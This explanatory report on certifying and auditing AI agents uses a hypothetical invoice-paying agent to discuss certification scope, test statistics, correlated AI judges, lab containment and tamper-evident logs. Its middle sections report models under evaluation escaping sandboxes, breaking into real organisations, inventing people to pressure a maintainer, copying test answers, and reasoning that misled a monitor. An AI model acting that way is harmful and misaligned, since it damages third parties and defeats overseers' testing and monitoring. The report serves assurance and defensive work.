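In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering that combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1 (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026). The two organisations call it the "first comprehensive, independent review of business risk" from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026).

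The two parts complement each other. The SOC 2 part could cover who has access to the purchasing agent's bank credentials, and the AIUC-1 part could cover what the agent does when someone sends a forged invoice to get it to misuse them. A thief could take the same money either by stealing the credentials and bypassing the agent or by fooling the agent with a forged invoice.

Combining the two assessments doesn't widen the scope of either, so it can't guarantee "comprehensive" coverage. If the accountant examined the developer's main computing platform and AIUC tested a version of the agent without access to the bank, a buyer could hold both reports and still have no evidence about payments. The buyer would need to check that both reports cover the same system.

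The partnership gives AIUC-1 the support of an established profession, which it had lacked, but doesn't seem to have changed who controls the scheme. In its November announcement, after the partnership began, Sensiba still called AIUC the accrediting body.

### A certificate for an agent that couldn't pay

Suppose the developer had AIUC certify a version of the purchasing agent that reads invoices, looks up the orders and recommends whether to pay, while a clerk makes the payment. The developer then sells a version with the payment tool switched on and shows buyers the first version's certificate.

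A buyer may conclude that the version without the payment tool met the requirements when the auditor and AIUC examined it. Some of that evidence still applies after the tool is added. If the agent kept one customer's supplier data away from another's, the tool probably won't change that. The developer's plans for handling a security breach are also the same. But the buyer has no certified evidence that the agent respects the 5,000-dollar limit, or that it won't split a large bill into smaller payments, because the certified version couldn't make payments.

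An agent that correctly recommended holding forged invoices may still pay them when it can. Cartagena and Teixeira, and Gupta and colleagues, found such a gap between words and actions. Errors also matter more when the agent makes payments rather than recommendations, because the money leaves the account before a clerk has the chance to catch the mistake.

The evidence usually carries over better when a buyer removes a tool than when a buyer adds one. If AIUC had certified the agent with the payment tool and a buyer switched that tool off, the agent couldn't make a wrong payment. But removing a tool isn't always safe. Without access to the ordering system, the agent would have nothing to compare an invoice with, and it might pay a forged bill that the certified version would have stopped.

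Zeltser criticizes AIUC-1 for letting the vendor set the scope of certification. The standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one and which one to certify. The vendor also chooses which tools, data flows and setting to include. A developer that expects problems with payments can leave them out and still receive a valid certificate.

In advice to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, AIUC itself has recommended a stricter approach, in which assurance for high-risk uses of AI ends in a conclusion about a specific deployment. The deployment's owner would first describe the use, the system's boundary, the controls and the remaining risk, and an independent party would then validate that description. Under that advice, a buyer of the purchasing agent couldn't rely on a certificate issued for a version without the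 payment tool.

This advice partly answers Zeltser's objection. It tells careful buyers what to do, but a developer could ignore it and still receive a certificate for the narrower version. Somebody does have to limit the scope, because an agent with 20 optional tools has more than a million possible combinations of them, too many for any certifier to test. The developer is a sensible party to propose a few, since it knows which combinations its customers use, but buyers may not see what it left out.

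Zeltser therefore tells buyers to identify the agent, tools, model versions and data flows that the audit covered, and to distrust a scope described only as "the agent". A useful scope statement for the purchasing agent would give its version number and underlying model, its access to the mailbox, the ordering system and the bank, its payment limit, and its restriction to paying suppliers on an approved list. Naming the product's untested tools would help even more, because a buyer could then quickly see that the audit left out the payment tool.

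### Other marks a buyer may meet

UL Solutions certifies products that contain AI under UL 3115, which covers a wider range of products than AIUC-1. The company's *UL 3115 AI Safety Certification Services for AI-Enabled Products* gives examples such as fault detection in machinery, heating and cooling controls, object recognition and customer service applications built on language models. Engineers assess each product's technical, ethical and governance aspects, such as its reliability, treatment of private data and documentation. They review the maker's evidence on design and testing and, where it applies, whether users can override the system. A product that passes may carry the UL Mark for AI Safety.

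The first UL 3115 certificates went to Qcells, a solar energy company, and Omniconn for what UL Solutions calls "autonomous AI systems". An autonomous system is not necessarily an agent in the sense used here. For example, a controller can adjust a building's temperature all day without a human but never plan a series of steps or choose among tools. The customer service applications on UL's list are closer to agents, especially if they can issue refunds. UL 3115 might one day cover the purchasing agent, but the first certificates provide little evidence of how well it would test one.

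The final stage of the evaluation includes both the certification decision and "remediation support", meaning help with correcting faults. Schellman also offers "certification guidance" along with collecting evidence for AIUC-1. Explaining which requirement a product missed does no harm, but UL's early rule against consulting on failed products would have barred an assessor from designing the correction.

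BSI announced three more schemes on 14 October 2026. According to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*, one tests finished applications built on language models, with the customer's own data, prompts and guardrails in place, and gives the customer an evaluation of strengths and weaknesses. Testing the finished application is the right approach, since a deployer's setup can change how a model behaves. But the listed measures include correct answers, factual consistency, toxicity and the quality of summaries, all of which concern text. They could show whether the purchasing agent misread the amount on an invoice, but not whether it paid that amount.

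Another BSI scheme, which leads to a certificate and the BSI Mark of Trust, assesses how well a company identifies and controls the risks of a specific AI product. For the purchasing agent, BSI might find that the developer had identified the risk of duplicate payments and added a check for them. This assessment is more specific to the product than ISO/IEC 42001, but it still provides only indirect evidence of how often the agent pays twice.

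The remaining scheme, a BSI pilot, covers biometric systems that European law classes as high-risk. It shows how an assessment's status can differ from its content. BSI is still seeking official designation under the EU's AI Act. Until it gets that, according to Biometric Update, it can help a company prepare for the legal assessment but can't provide the formal certification.

A developer may also say that it follows guidance from NIST. BSI bases its risk management scheme partly on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, and Schellman says AIUC-1 draws on it too. But Zeltser points out that both the framework and NIST's Cyber AI Profile, a 2025 draft on cybersecurity and AI, are guidance with no direct route to certification. A developer's claim to follow them is therefore a self-declaration unless an outside body has assessed it.

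### Who should own the standard

ISO/IEC 42001 is a consensus standard, so committees of experts from many countries had to agree on it. AIUC and UL Solutions own their standards. SOC 2 falls in between, because a professional body controls the criteria but asks the public to comment on changes.

Company-owned standards can change faster. According to Fin, AIUC says it updates AIUC-1 every quarter. The AICPA opened a consultation on new SOC 2 criteria in late October 2026, and CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026) gives 15 January 2027 as the deadline. That eleven-week comment period is nearly as long as the interval between AIUC's updates. UL Solutions likewise says that UL 3115 bridges the gap between fast-moving technology and formal standards development.

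Because AIUC-1 is revised quickly, two agents certified under it in the same year may have met different requirements. A buyer comparing them needs to know the version of the standard as well as the version of the agent. Some parts of a standard also need revising more often than others. "Pay no invoice without a matching order" will probably still be a good rule in ten years, while the tricks that fool an agent may change within months. A consensus body could maintain the rule and let a laboratory update the attacks, but someone would then have to check that the laboratory hadn't made them easier.

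AIUC-1 is fairly open in the sense that people can read it, which is separate from whether they can influence it. Independent websites reproduce its requirements, whereas ISO charges for copies of its standards. But outsiders can't repeat the tests from the requirements alone. LatticeFlow AI matches the controls in such frameworks to concrete pass-or-fail tests, but had not yet done so for the January 2026 version of AIUC-1.

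Fewer people can influence AIUC-1. The main outside influence is a consortium of security leaders, which grew from more than 60 members in February 2026, by Schellman's count, to more than 250 by the time KPMG announced that its own agent had been certified. Many members work for large companies that buy agents, and buyers have good reason to want a strict standard. But KPMG joined the consortium when it made that announcement, so it now helps shape requirements that it has to meet. Small suppliers who might wait months for a wrongly withheld payment are unlikely to be members, and AIUC-1 doesn't have to meet OSHA's requirements for consulting users and consumers.

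Industry can control consensus committees too, because large companies can pay staff to attend years of meetings, which a consumer group or a small supplier can rarely afford. But the committee's rules require several parties to agree, so one company can't easily weaken a requirement alone. AIUC needs no such agreement, and arc42, a software architecture project, warns that AIUC-1 is the commercial initiative of one small company. In Zeltser's view, AIUC calls it a "standard" on its own authority. A competitor or a group of buyers could write a stricter standard, but they would have to persuade developers to pay for a harder test.

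## What behavioural tests can establish

A harder test is worth paying for only if buyers can tell what the result means. The technical tests behind AIUC-1 are behavioural, meaning that a tester puts the agent in a situation and records what it does. A clean result proves more when the situations are realistic, numerous and varied. A buyer can check part of this with simple arithmetic.

### Building a test for the purchasing agent

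The tester begins with a task, such as working through 40 invoices in a mailbox. To avoid spending real money, the tester simulates the tools the agent needs. The mailbox and ordering system contain invented messages and orders, and a mock bank confirms each payment without moving any money. The agent gets the permissions named in the certificate's scope, including the 5,000-dollar limit. The tester then adds a problem, which may be an attack, such as a forged invoice with new bank details, or an honest mistake, such as a supplier sending the same bill twice. Finally, the tester scores the run, for example with a short program that checks the mock bank's records to see where each payment went.

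A mistake in how a test is set up can produce a misleading pass. If a mock bank never drops a connection, the test can't show whether the agent pays twice after an interruption. If the tester sets a lower payment limit than the customer does, the agent will look safer than it is.

A failure is stronger evidence than a pass. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that a system that completes a task has proved it can do at least that much. Similarly, an agent that pays a forger once has proved that a forger can fool it. A pass proves only that the agent behaved properly in the test runs, and it supports statistical predictions only about tasks drawn from the same set.

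### What 5,000 clean runs show

Suppose a certifier draws tasks at random from a large pool, runs the agent on n of them, and never sees a wrong payment. The agent's true failure rate, p, may be zero, or it may just be too low to have shown up. The chance of getting through one run without a failure is 1 − p, so the chance of getting through n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. The certifier can rule out, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, any failure rate that would have given a clean record less than a 5 percent chance. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the upper limit:

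p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Beyond a few dozen runs, this is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

AI News' *ElevenLabs Introduces AI Agent Insurance for Enterprise Voice AI Deployment* reports that AIUC-1 certification requires more than 5,000 adversarial simulations. If an agent completed 5,000 independent runs without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate would be 3/5,000, or 0.06 percent. The true rate could be much lower, but the test can't distinguish an agent that never fails from one that fails 600 times in a million similar tasks. A company that pays 20,000 invoices a year could therefore make up to 12 wrong payments, worth as much as 60,000 dollars if each were just under the 5,000-dollar limit.

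Ruling out rarer failures takes many more runs. To show that the agent fails less than once in 100,000 tasks, the certifier needs about 300,000 runs without a failure. That may be feasible for simulated invoices, which an agent can process quickly, but not for long tasks. In the hacking tests described below, the runs that went wrong took between 10 and 34 hours each, and 300,000 runs of ten hours would take three million hours.

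One failure in 5,000 runs would raise the upper limit to about 0.095 percent. A developer might then correct the fault, repeat the same 5,000 runs and claim the original 0.06 percent. The certifier shouldn't accept that claim unless the repeat uses new tasks from the pool, because the developer has now seen the test and may have fixed only how the agent handles the invoice that caused the failure.

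A large total can also include only a few relevant tests. According to AI News, ElevenLabs put its voice agents through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. Divided equally, that would be about 417 tests per category, and even passing all of them would leave an upper limit of 0.72 percent on the failure rate in each category. A buyer of the purchasing agent should therefore ask how many tests covered unauthorised payments.

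### When the runs resemble one another

These limits assume that each run gives new information, but this is rarely true. A tester typically writes a template, such as a forged invoice from a known supplier, and uses software to change the names, amounts and wording to produce 100 variants. An agent that spots the forgery in the first few variants will probably spot it in most of the others, so the later variants add little information.

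Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this, because neighbours tend to give similar answers. If each template has m variants, and ρ is the correlation between the results of two variants of the same template, then n runs are worth roughly this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

All the runs count if the correlation is 0, but each template counts only once if it is 1. With 50 templates, 100 variants of each and a correlation of 0.2, the denominator is 1 + 99 × 0.2, or 20.8, so the 5,000 runs count as about 240 independent runs. The upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.06 percent to about 1.25 percent, and the company with 20,000 invoices could make up to 250 wrong payments a year.

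This is an approximation, because the formula describes how precisely a sample measures an average, and using its result in 3/n applies it to a somewhat different purpose. It also assumes that all the templates have the same number of variants and the same correlation. A harder problem is that a certifier can't estimate the correlation from a perfect record, since there are no failures to compare. The certifier has to use a value from earlier tests in which similar agents did fail, or publish the upper limit for several possible correlations. In the worst case, a correlation of 1, the upper limit from the same 5,000 runs would be nearly 6 percent.

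Adding variants hardly helps. At a correlation of 0.2, 50 templates can't provide more information than 250 independent runs, even with a million variants each. But 1,000 templates with five variants each, also 5,000 runs, would be equivalent to about 2,800 independent runs and lower the limit to about 0.11 percent. Writing 1,000 different templates requires people who understand invoice fraud, and they cost more than software that rewords an existing template. A buyer therefore learns more from the number of templates than from the number of tests.

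### Panels of AI judges

Some results are hard to score with a simple program, such as whether the agent's email to a supplier was misleading. Testers often have a language model judge these, and sometimes several that vote. Like test variants made from the same template, the votes are not independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither, using 1,000 items that had each been labelled by 100 people. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, so the nine votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise the total above about 2.6.

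When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, compared with 99.99 percent for nine independent judges of the same ability. The full panel also did no better than its best member.

*SynthAVE* (2026) found a similar overlap when 21 judge configurations checked labels for online shopping. Together, the 21 judges were worth about 2.6 independent votes. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding a new family helps more than using a new prompt with an existing one. The panel still outperformed each of its members, which suggests that panels can be useful. Neither study had judges score the actions of agents, where the correlation might be higher or lower.

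Some of the overlap remains even when the judges are unrelated. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which people independently wrote 27 programs to the same specification. The programs failed together far more often than expected by chance. Judges built on different models may likewise miss the same difficult cases.

The overlap is most harmful when the judges share a model with the agent they are judging. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's analysis, a shared component makes both miss some faults for the same reason, and extra judges with that component never catch them. If the model behind the purchasing agent overlooks a certain kind of altered bank details, and the certifier uses ten copies of that model as judges, all ten may approve the payment. With values that Ghanem and Al-Bander assumed for illustration, a company's audit team using a second agent and the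 provider's logs would find only 5.9 percent of the faults it could in principle see. The figure illustrates how much shared weaknesses can reduce the value of a second check, but nobody has measured it in real audits.

For payments, the certifier can mostly avoid the problem by using a program, which doesn't share a model with the agent, to compare the mock bank's records with the orders. A clerk can check any unclear cases.

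### Attackers and unfamiliar tasks

The upper limit on the failure rate applies only to tasks like those in the pool. No number of random runs can put a limit on a fraudster's success rate, because he doesn't choose invoices at random. He keeps changing the wording until something works, then sends the successful version to every company that uses the agent. If one wording in 100,000 fools the agent, a random test of 5,000 has about a 95% chance of missing it, yet a fraudster who has found that wording might succeed nearly every time.

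A certifier can hire people to attack the agent as a fraudster would, changing their approach after each refusal. It should report how many people tried, for how long, and what they knew about the agent. A finding that three specialists failed to steal any money in 80 hours would be useful evidence of how hard the agent is to fool, but it wouldn't establish a failure rate, since a fourth might succeed in the first hour.

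Ordinary customers can also bring tasks that the tester never included. If the test pool held only English invoices in dollars, a clean record is weak evidence that the agent can handle a Polish invoice in zlotys. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results are informative beyond the specific settings tested. Certifiers can cover more of these tasks by building templates from invoices that deployers have received, but they can't include kinds of invoice that nobody has seen yet.

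### Changes that call for a new test

A changed agent also differs from the one the certifier tested. Kalkar and colleagues would not automatically apply a finding even to a new workflow, customer base or jurisdiction. Taken literally, their rule could require a full test after every small edit, so a workable rule has to base retesting on what each change could do.

| Change to the purchasing agent | What it could affect | Reasonable response |
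|---|---|---|
| New underlying model | Any of its behaviour | The certificate lapses until the agent passes a full test on fresh tasks |
| New tool, such as access to payroll | Actions it couldn't take before | The certificate doesn't cover the new version until the certifier tests the tool together with the old ones |
| Higher payment limit | The size of each loss | Retest payments and the splitting of bills before raising it |
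| Removal of a control, such as the block on unapproved suppliers | Errors that the control used to stop | The certificate lapses |
| Rewritten instructions | Which invoices it pays | Retest a sample, then everything if its behaviour has changed |
| Invoices from a new country | Tasks outside the pool | Add templates and test them first |
| Lower limit or shorter supplier list | Usually little | Tell the certifier and run a short check |

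Instructions are the hardest case, because developers edit them often. One added instruction reduced forbidden calls in Cartagena and Teixeira's trials, so another edit could presumably increase them. Testing the agent on 300 fresh, independent tasks would be a reasonable first check. If it passed them all, the certifier could rule out a failure rate above 1 percent. That would catch an edit that greatly raised the failure rate, but it wouldn't show that the rate was still below the 0.06 percent limit from the full test.

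Regular retests, such as AIUC's quarterly ones, are a useful backstop for changes that the developer didn't report or didn't think important.

### When agents under test reached real systems

In 2026, several AI models attacked real organisations while testers were measuring their hacking skills. Some of these tests came from Irregular, a private company that tests new models for AI developers. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all compromised outside organisations during Irregular's tests.

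Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes a test in which the model had to help a malicious employee steal data from a medium-sized company. Irregular built a simulated company and invented a name for it, but missed that a real web domain had the same name. The test environment also had unintended internet access. The model attacked the simulation in most runs, but targeted the real domain in a few.

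At least two companies contributed to the error. Irregular built the environment, and Anthropic wrote the prompt, which told its model Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. The prompt set no limits on where Claude could look for its target. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the error to a misunderstanding between the two companies and says that neither knew about the open connection.

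Anthropic began checking its old tests in July, after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Among 141,006 runs, it found six in which Claude had broken into the real systems of three organisations. In the most serious case, Claude gained access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, it published malicious software that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. Anthropic initially reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

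In August, Anthropic found a seventh run, from January 2026, which its first search had missed. That search relied on an AI agent to go through the records. A later scan of about 481 million records found no other case as serious.

Irregular disabled the test, reviewed its logs and made sure the affected organisations were told. It also promised more manual review of what models do during tests, and a check before each run for names that match real ones. According to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026), chief executive Dan Lahav said that the isolation controls had not been configured and that Irregular corrected this the same day. But Anthropic's cases run from January to July, so the fault, or several similar ones, went unnoticed for about half a year.

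The two companies' accounts also differ. Irregular traces the issue to a single test scenario, while Anthropic says its first three incidents each involved a different one. Both could be right if the scenarios shared one faulty setup, but an outsider can't tell. A critic told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that "Nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader", because Irregular gave no dates, named nobody responsible for the corrections, and set no criteria for judging them.

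The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in July. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models. AISI set up the test itself and deliberately gave the agents internet access, as a human attacker would have. It also switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst sequence, it tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

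AISI stopped the runs within an hour of discovering the activity on 28 July, but the agents had started three days earlier. The alert came from general security monitoring, since nobody had set up monitoring for the test itself. Some prompts also wrongly suggested to the agent that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the task. AISI doesn't consider this a full explanation, because some agents behaved the same way when they had everything they needed.

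AISI then paused its riskiest hacking tests. By 1 October it had tightened its controls on internet access, introduced live monitoring and revised how it designs tests, and was resuming most of its work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

The attack on Hugging Face happened during a test that OpenAI ran itself, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* explains that OpenAI's agents broke out through a previously unknown flaw. Irregular could have prevented its incidents by closing a connection, whereas OpenAI needed further barriers behind the one that failed.

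An agent that escapes its test environment can also spoil the test result. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, got around the restrictions of a test environment and copied the answers from a public website, according to InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026). Its score on those questions would not measure its ability.

### The same test, run again

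These incidents provide some of the best evidence on how much an agent's behaviour varies between runs. In one of Anthropic's first three incidents, an unreleased research model broke into a company's systems, realised that they were real, and stopped. When Anthropic restarted the model from various points in the record, it continued the attack in most of the reruns. A tester who had seen only the original run would have overestimated how likely the model was to stop.

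AISI's results also varied from run to run. GPT-5.6 Sol acted outside its task in one of 35 runs, and Mythos 5 did so in nine of 43. A tester who ran Mythos 5 only once would probably have seen nothing wrong. The runs weren't independent either, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

Other failures are far rarer. Irregular says its incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after the model had taken hundreds of steps. A test of 5,000 independent runs would have at least a 60% chance of missing a failure that rare. A test that stopped each run after 50 steps would probably miss it every time.

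A certifier should run each scenario several times and publish the results for each one as well as the average, because a single run can't show whether an agent always fails on certain scenarios or sometimes fails on any of them. Suppose a purchasing agent handles 90 percent of difficult invoices correctly. It might always fail on the same tenth of them, in which case the developer can look for a specific fault. Or it might have a 90 percent chance of handling each invoice correctly. It would then get eight out of eight attempts right only 43 percent of the time, and the deployer would need to check every payment.

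### Agents that suspect a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that somebody is testing it, which may change how it behaves. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam warned in a statement quoted by NPR that testers are losing the ability to test how models behave when they believe nobody is watching. Mallen was more reassuring about the models' motives, telling NPR that there is fairly strong evidence that current systems don't game their tasks to pursue some long-term goal.

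Anthropic's study of the Mythos 5 incident suggests that awareness is hard to measure. During the incident, the model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic reran it from points in the record, changing the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model became more likely to mention possible harm, but it still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that were shown the same tool outputs without the earlier context were much more likely to take them as signs of a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model's belief that it was in a simulation came partly from biased reasoning, which let it carry on with the task.

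Mythos 5's answers also depended on who it thought would read them. It was more willing to admit possible harm when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see its answers. A tester therefore can't measure evaluation awareness just by asking the model or counting how often it mentions a test.

One of the judges was a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning and looks for sabotage and recklessness. When Anthropic gave it the records of the incidents, it missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to treat the systems as simulated.

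Anthropic then built a simulated version of the situation, in which the only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30 percent. That difference is another reason to retest an agent after its model changes. But the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated, so the 30 percent figure may overstate how often they would harm a real company. All these figures come from one developer's study of its own models.

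An AI agent that checked invoices more carefully when it detected signs of a test would mislead a certifier. The usual comparison is Volkswagen, which admitted in 2015 that its diesel cars contained software that could recognise an official emissions test. The software ran the full pollution controls during the test and reduced them on the road. Researchers had found the difference by measuring exhaust in normal driving.

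The comparison is less useful for assigning blame. People at Volkswagen wrote the software to pass the test, so investigators could look for the code and whoever had ordered it. Anthropic searched its training data for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found no single cause. A certifier could inspect every line of the purchasing agent's software and find nothing about tests, because anything the model has learned about them comes from its training.

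An agent that thinks it is being tested can also behave worse than it otherwise would. Volkswagen's cars performed better under test, but Mythos 5 attacked real systems while claiming to be in a simulation. If the purchasing agent decided that a payment wasn't real, it might pay an invoice it would otherwise have held, and the test would make it look more dangerous than it is. A certifier who detects evaluation awareness therefore can't correct for it just by marking the agent down.

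Volkswagen's critics could drive the cars on ordinary roads. The nearest equivalent for the purchasing agent would be to connect it to a real bank and let it make small payments between accounts that the tester owns. The tester could then lose little more than the transfer fees. Other signs of a test would remain, such as an unusual number of forged invoices, so the tester should mix a few forged ones into weeks of ordinary invoices. Records of real use would show how the agent behaves outside a test, provided that somebody checks them.

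### What a laboratory has to contain

More realistic tests tend to need more access to the outside world. Irregular argues that internet access is sometimes essential, because real attackers use the internet and a test without it would be less informative. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and says most evaluation doesn't need it either, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. It has built an offline collection of web pages for agents to browse instead. In an open letter reported by InfoCom, 499 signatories call for models with hacking skills to be disconnected by default.

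Testing agents without an internet connection is the safer starting point, though it has a drawback. The research model in Anthropic's incident spent a long time checking whether its internet connection was real and wrongly decided that it was in a replica of the whole internet. If developers routinely train and test agents in such replicas, agents may have more reason to think the real internet is a replica too.

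A laboratory should have to demonstrate that its containment works, since both Anthropic and Irregular believed that theirs did. Before each series of runs, a program inside the test environment should try to reach the internet to confirm that it can't. Where a test needs a connection, guidance published in October by three US agencies recommends that operators allow only listed destinations and route the traffic through a monitored gateway. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the guidance also tells operators to check that the monitoring, logs and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting agents. Australian government guidance from November, *Securing AI testing environments*, recommends passwords and keys that expire quickly. It also warns, as Anthropic's experience confirms, against relying only on prompts or a model's own safeguards.

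The laboratory also needs a person or program to monitor the agent during the run. This is difficult in hacking tests, because the agent is supposed to attack things and most monitors raise an alarm at every attack. Irregular describes the difficulty as finding the real problem among so much activity that looks suspicious. Monitoring the purchasing agent is much easier, because it has no reason to contact anything except the mock mailbox, ordering system and bank.

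A laboratory should keep real passwords, customer data and payment systems out of an agent's reach even when the test environment is well isolated. OpenAI had its own agents attack the new environment, and they found ways out of the virtual machines meant to hold them. OpenAI has since fixed those flaws, but a laboratory should assume that others exist.

SC Media adds that if a tester discovers a faulty setup three months after a test, it should be able to tell each customer whether the fault affected their runs. To do this, the tester needs a record of the configuration used for every run. A certifier could also use this record to identify which certificates were based on faulty tests.

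A laboratory that tests only purchasing agents doesn't need all the precautions of one that tests hacking, but it could still do harm. An invented supplier might share a name with a real company, and the agent might email that company about a fraud that never happened. If somebody connected a real bank account by mistake, the agent could use it to pay a forged invoice. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes that the US guidance lists unauthorised financial transactions among its examples of an AI agent escaping its operator's control. The laboratory should check every invented name and address, use accounts that can't reach real suppliers, and practise stopping a run.

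Public laboratories need to meet the same conditions. AISI had no client and still left internet access open, because it had accepted the risk with earlier models and didn't reconsider soon enough as they improved. It published a fuller account than Irregular did, including the number of runs, the models involved and its own mistakes. Irregular waited until its customers had made their own statements. An accreditor could require public and private laboratories to prove that their containment works before they test an agent.

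## What logs of agent actions would need to show

To find out what a purchasing agent did with a customer's money last month, an auditor needs the action log, which records the agent's instructions, permissions and actions, and the effects of those actions. Tests on simulated invoices can't show this, even if a certifier runs thousands of them. How much a log proves depends on what it contains and on who could have changed or omitted entries. A developer can meet AIUC-1's core logging requirement with a log that its own engineers can edit.

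### Reconstructing one payment

Suppose a supplier complains that its $4,800 invoice hasn't been paid. The deployer finds that the purchasing agent sent the money, but to an account the supplier has never used. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) presents a log designed for such disputes, with eight fields for every action an agent takes. Adapted to this payment, the log would need the following.

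| What the log must contain | Question that nobody can answer without it |
|---|---|
| Who authorised the agent to pay | Did anyone entitled to spend the company's money ask for this? |
| Version of the agent, its model and its tools | Was this the agent that the certifier tested? |
| Instructions and inputs, including the original invoice | Did the agent follow the company's rules or a sentence hidden in the invoice? |
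| Permissions in force at that moment | Was the limit still 5,000 dollars, and was the account on the approved list? |
| Every tool call, with its exact details, and every result | Did the agent look up the order, and what did the ordering system return? |
| Human approvals, with the amount and account | Did a clerk approve this payment or a different one? |
| Effect in the outside system | Did the bank move the money, and did it do so once or twice? |

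Each entry also needs a timestamp, and all entries for the same payment need to share an identifier. Without these, an auditor who finds two payments of 4,800 dollars on the same day can't tell which approval belongs to which payment.

Bindschaedler and colleagues record both the action the model proposed and the command the software carried out. If the model proposed the supplier's usual account and the bank received a different one, something between the model and the bank changed it. If the model proposed the wrong account, the auditor should look at the invoice. An auditor with only one of the two entries couldn't tell these cases apart.

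Approvals are easy to record badly. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, describes a hypothetical firm whose agent sends emails. The firm's policy requires a person to use an authorisation server, a separate system that issues permissions, to approve each email with an attachment. For one such email, the agent's log records a user's confirmation in the chat window, but the server's log contains no permission. The missing permission is enough to contradict the firm's claim that it follows the policy. The agent's entry proves only that its interface recorded a confirmation under somebody's account.

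The purchasing agent's approvals should therefore come from a system that the agent can't write to, and should state the amount and the bank account. Otherwise a clerk might approve 4,800 dollars for the usual account and the agent might use that approval to pay a fraudster. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) lists a mismatch between the approved action and the executed one among the main threats to agent records. Zhao points out that a draft internet standard for agent identity lists seven minimum audit fields, including the action requested but not details such as the recipient, so a log could meet that minimum without showing where the money went.

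### Why the agent's explanation is weak evidence

The agent's own explanation of the payment is the quickest evidence to get, but it can repeat the mistake that caused the payment because it is another output of the same model. If a forged invoice led the agent to believe that the supplier had changed banks, the agent will give that change as its reason for the payment.

The reasoning that a model writes before it acts has the same weakness. Such reasoning misled the monitor that missed Mythos 5's attack on real systems. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave raw reasoning out of their log because its form varies between models and versions, it can expose private data and trade secrets, and some developers' contracts may forbid customers from logging it. An investigator can still use it for leads, but has to check them against the tool calls and the bank's records.

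### Four grades of evidence

Ghanem and Al-Bander grade evidence from 0 to 3 according to who could falsify it without detection. Grade 0 is the agent's own account of what it did. Grade 1 is an ordinary log kept by the provider, the company that supplies the model or runs the agent's software. At grade 2, the provider signs the log and an outside witness holds a fingerprint of it. Grade 3 adds hardware attestation, in which a processor issues a cryptographic proof of which code produced a record.

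| Tampering | Grade 0: agent's narrative | Grade 1: provider's log | Grade 2: signed and witnessed log | Grade 3: hardware-attested log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent misreports what it did | Hidden | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed |
| The deployer or hosting company edits the log later | Hidden | Hidden | Exposed | Exposed |
| The provider rewrites the log later | Hidden | Hidden | Exposed | Exposed |
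| The provider invents a record before the witness gets the fingerprint | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Exposed |
| An attacker breaks the processor's own protection | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |

For the misdirected payment, a provider's log would show whether the agent was wrong about which account it had paid, but not whether an administrator had changed the account number in the log the next morning.

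### Hash chains and outside witnesses

The fingerprint is a hash, a short string of fixed length that a hash function computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, changing a single digit gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. A hash chain links the records of a log together. If r_i is record number i, H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end, then

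h_i = H(h_(i−1) ‖ r_i)

Each hash is computed from the new record and the previous hash, so it depends on every earlier record too. Suppose the payment of 4,800 dollars is record 3 of 1,000, and the administrator changes its account number. This changes h_3 and every later hash up to h_1000. Anyone who holds the original h_1000 can recompute the chain and discover that somebody has changed the log.

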